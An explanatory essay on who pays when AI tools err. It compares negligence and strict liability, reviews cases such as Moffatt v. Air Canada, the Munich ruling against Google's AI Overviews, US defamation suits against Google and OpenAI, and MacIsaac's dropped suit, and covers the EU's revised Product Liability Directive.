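The weakest part of the argument for holding a company liable for its AI tool's errors is the claim that only the company can fix the tool. Usually only the lab that built a bank's chatbot can retrain it, and the lab may never hear from the bank's customers. That is a reason for the bank and the lab to share the cost of errors, which they can do by contract, but not a reason to make the customer pay.

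AI tools' mistakes harm people outside the companies that use them, but customers also benefit from these tools. Klarna's customers, for example, got answers in two minutes instead of eleven. However, the customers who benefit from quick answers are usually not the ones harmed by wrong answers, and they don't compensate those who are harmed.

The argument leaves open whether the company should pay for every error or only for those it should have prevented.

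### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires it to pay for harm caused by its product or activity even if it was careful.

Suppose a company's chatbot makes 50 serious errors a year, and each costs a customer $10,000. Having people check the riskiest answers would cost the company $200,000 a year and prevent 30 of the errors, saving customers $300,000. A court would probably call the company careless for not doing this. American lawyers call this comparison the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 weighed the cost of a precaution against the harm it could be expected to prevent.

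Under negligence, the company would owe $300,000 for the 30 preventable errors if it skipped the check, so it runs the check for $200,000. It then owes nothing for the other 20 errors, and customers bear the $200,000 in losses from them. Under strict liability, the company also runs the check, because skipping it would cost $500,000 and running it costs $400,000, half for the check and half for the remaining errors.

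If the check would prevent only 10 errors, it would cost $200,000 to save $100,000, so skipping it is reasonable and the company does so under both rules. The company then pays nothing under negligence but pays for all 50 errors under strict liability.

| Rule | Errors the check would prevent | Does the company run it? | Company pays | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 30 or 10 | No | $0 | $500,000 |
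| Negligence | 30 | Yes | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Negligence | 10 | No | $0 | $500,000 |
| Strict liability | 30 | Yes | $400,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | 10 | No | $500,000 | $0 |

So the choice of rule doesn't affect the check, but it can affect whether the company launches the chatbot. Say the chatbot saves $450,000 a year in wages. With the good check, the chatbot is worth launching under either rule. With the poor one, negligence leaves the company $450,000 better off while its customers lose $500,000. Strict liability would leave the company $50,000 worse off, so it would wait for a better chatbot. The legal economist Steven Shavell made the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

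These figures assume that every injured customer claims. If only one in ten does, skipping the good check costs the company about $30,000 under either rule, so it will skip a check that would have saved its customers about $300,000. More than two-thirds of them would have to claim before the check paid for itself. Most chatbot errors cost people far less than $10,000, and hardly anyone sues over a small sum. The share of customers who claim may matter more than which rule a country picks.

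### Warnings, delays, small firms and rare errors

Companies often reply that they warned people, as Google does on its help page, which says that AI Overviews will make mistakes. A warning should reduce a company's responsibility somewhat, because a person who bets their savings on a chatbot's answer after reading one has also been careless. But a warning only helps people who can check the answer, and an airline's customer can only check the airline's policy with the airline. It doesn't help a person the answer defames, because that person is not the reader who was warned.

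A more serious objection is that liability delays useful tools. Suppose the chatbot with the poor check also saved customers $100,000 worth of waiting time. It would then do slightly more good than harm, but a strictly liable company would still hold it back, because the company can't charge for the time customers save. This is a good reason to prefer negligence in some settings. Still, liability delays harmful tools more than harmless ones. Even strict liability would probably have cost little at the company that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, where human agents could catch the assistant's errors.

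Small firms can fairly complain about fixed costs, because a check that costs $200,000 for a firm with a hundred thousand customers costs about as much for a firm with a thousand. Negligence law already allows for this. At a firm a tenth the size, the check would prevent three errors instead of 30, so the firm could reasonably skip it. Under strict liability, the firm would pay in proportion to its size, for five errors a year, but one very large claim could still ruin it. Insurance helps, and so does a contract requiring the chatbot's supplier to cover such claims, though a small firm may lack the bargaining power to get that contract.

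Companies may also argue in their defense that errors are rare. Rarity can show that a company took reasonable care, so it matters under negligence. It is a weak argument against liability in general, because a company whose tool seldom harms anyone will seldom have to pay damages. If a rare error does enormous damage, the company can usually bear the loss better than the person harmed.

### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

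Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the airline's rule that it didn't give the discount after a trip.

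Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund and took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Its 2024 decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, is probably still the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake.

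To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless about it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that in effect the airline was calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This phrase is Rivers's reading of the argument, which he called "remarkable", though news reports often attribute it to Air Canada. He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

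Rivers also rejected the defense that the right answer was one click away. Air Canada hadn't explained why its bereavement travel page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. Careful human work can also contain errors. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, but Rivers twice made a $10 mistake in adding up the fares, both times at Moffatt's expense.

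*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent for AI, though many people cite it as one. The chatbot may well not have been a language model, since the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. An employee argued the airline's side, and Air Canada relied on its contract terms without submitting them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. The post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on Barry Sookman's blog treats it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

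The decision shows how negligence can come close to strict liability. Rivers never examined how Air Canada had tested the chatbot, because the airline offered no evidence about it. He concluded from the wrong answer and the airline's poor explanations that it hadn't taken reasonable care. A company that kept records of its tests could defend itself better, which gives companies a reason to test.

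### Google and the Munich publishers

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes". It described subscription traps, demands for money customers had already paid, and frequent name changes to make the firm hard to trace. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. A search six days later produced similar accusations.

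None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the shady companies named in the Overview. The top source, a law firm's warning, was about a different business and didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a company it owns, which makes books and magazines about technology and history, had their lawyers write to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 the search still gave much the same answer, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

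The publishers then asked a Munich court for a preliminary injunction, a quick order to stop while any fuller dispute goes on. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated May 28 but made international news only in June.

German law lets a person or company demand that someone stop violating its rights even if the violator wasn't careless, so the court mainly had to decide whether the false statements were Google's. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine merely makes other people's pages findable, so it has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews, that the complaint hadn't shown an obvious violation, and that real customers had posted many complaints about the publisher's subscriptions and service.

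The court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements because Google's AI had answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice on what to do. Above all, the text contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms (line 2 of the argument above).

The court also explained why the 2018 protection didn't apply to Overviews. The Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines because nobody could use the internet without them and because they can't vet every page they list. People can manage without Overviews, and Google can check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone. The publishers would also have had nobody else to sue over the invented claims, since no website had published them.

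Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. German courts already apply this to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The Overviews made sense on their own and gave readers no sign that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature wouldn't be much use if everyone had to check every link. In Pew's browsing data, hardly anyone clicked the links in a summary, which supports the court's view.

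Each time Google repeats the banned statements, the court can fine it up to €250,000. The order isn't limited to Germany. Google had pointed out that the offending text no longer appeared, and newer Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. But the court thought the old claims could reappear, since Google had made no binding promise to prevent it.

The publishers won only part of their case. They failed to stop the claim that they work with a debt collector, because they hadn't shown it was untrue and the court didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. They also had to pay a fifth of the court costs. They received no damages because they had asked only for an order to stop. A claim for damages would generally require them to prove fault.

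Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but finds the court's theory of liability much less ordinary. The theory goes further than Moffatt's case because the publishers had no dealings with Google over the search and did not rely on anything it told them.

### Google's appeal and a court in Berlin

Google said it would appeal, and the ruling wasn't yet final on June 12, according to Connor (2026) in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The order binds Google in the meantime. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily so that the vast majority of Overviews are accurate. In a statement to The Decoder, Google also said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way Overviews work (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*).

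Most of Google's AI Overviews don't contain invented links between companies, which were a specific error in this case. But some of the court's reasons, such as the AI's use of its own words and headings, apply to nearly every Overview. A higher court could uphold the order on the narrower ground that Google is responsible for claims that aren't in its sources.

Google will probably cite a Berlin court that reached the opposite conclusion in early June. In a different kind of case, that court treated an Overview as a form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two rulings as the start of a debate. The Berlin view is easier to defend when an Overview accurately repeats a public page whose owner the injured person can sue. It makes little sense when the accusation appears only in the Overview.

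### The open question in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects internet companies from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people who object to a search result or a restaurant review usually can't sue Google or the review site. The law doesn't protect a company that helped create the information.

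A forum user wrote the joke behind the advice to put glue on pizza, so if a reader fell ill, Google could argue that someone else had provided the information. No one else provided the invented scam links in Munich, so Section 230 probably wouldn't cover them. Summaries that paraphrase a page and make it slightly worse fall between these two cases, and American courts could spend years on them.

The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reports that no court had explicitly extended the protection to AI-generated text, and argues that none should. It cites a suit in which Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, accuses Google of showing an AI Overview with false claims that appeared nowhere else online. The legal blog post *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* also says that, under US law, Google could be liable for its AI's output where it couldn't be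 for search results.

An AI company without Section 230 protection could still win a defamation case, because American public figures have to prove that a defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, and private people usually have to prove at least negligence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Google made almost the same argument about warnings in Munich and lost.

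The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over answers from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, that allegedly accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). According to Claims Journal (2026), she called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this early stage on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later.

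Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says the chatbot told him so. Adams let the claim stand for now because the parties had not yet exchanged evidence. The chatbot's statement is very weak evidence, since a language model can make up a plausible account of its own design as easily as a plausible court record.

*Generative AI and Section 230*, an April 2026 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that many of the first disputes over conversational AI depend on product liability, negligence or discrimination law. Section 230's protection may never come up in those cases.

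### The lawsuit Ashley MacIsaac dropped

A lawsuit by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac nearly gave Canada its own legal test of AI Overviews. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, canceled his concert after seeing an Overview that called him a convicted sex offender. According to the lawsuit, the Overview listed sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and said he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac has said the claims came from articles about another man with the same last name. The First Nation apologized to him publicly, and he complained in the lawsuit that Google never had.

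MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that he claimed defamation and defective design, arguing that Google knew or should have known that Overviews could return false information. He also argued that Google should be no less liable for its software's statements than for a human spokesperson's.

MacIsaac's suit against Google could have been strong, because Canadian defamation law, unlike American law, doesn't generally require the plaintiff to prove carelessness. But he ended it on July 29. According to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026), the notice gives no reason, and neither he nor Google answered questions about it. He may have settled, run short of money or tired of the case. No court tested his claims, so Canada has a ruling on an $812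 refund but none on an AI Overview that lost him a concert and, he said, made him afraid to go on stage.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

Strict liability for software will soon be much clearer in the European Union. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market after that deadline.

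The directive makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially.

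Several of the rules deal with problems that AI makes worse. A manufacturer stays liable for defects that appear after the sale through updates or continued learning, as long as it controls the product. It can't use its terms of use to exclude liability. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product is defective if the company refuses, which would help a customer who can't see inside a model. The injured person can also sue the maker of a defective component, so a laboratory whose model is part of another firm's product may have to pay too.

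Only individual people can claim for their losses, which must be of certain kinds:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- the loss or corruption of data, unless the owner uses it for work

The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, or invasions of privacy and discrimination on their own. It wouldn't help in any of the cases above. Moffatt overpaid for a ticket, which is a purely financial loss. The Munich publishers are companies. MacIsaac's lost fee and damaged reputation wouldn't count, though a diagnosed psychological injury might. The directive would be more useful to someone whose AI assistant deletes years of family photos.

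Wrong advice that injures somebody is a harder case. The directive counts software as a product but doesn't count information as one. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product after a reader hurt her foot by following its advice on applying grated horseradish. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the company would say it had only supplied information, and the reader would say the program was defective because it produced dangerous answers. The reader seems to have the better argument, since a chatbot's maker can test and correct the program that writes the advice, but courts will have to decide.

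People with purely financial losses still have to rely on their own country's law of contract and negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, and withdrew it in 2025.
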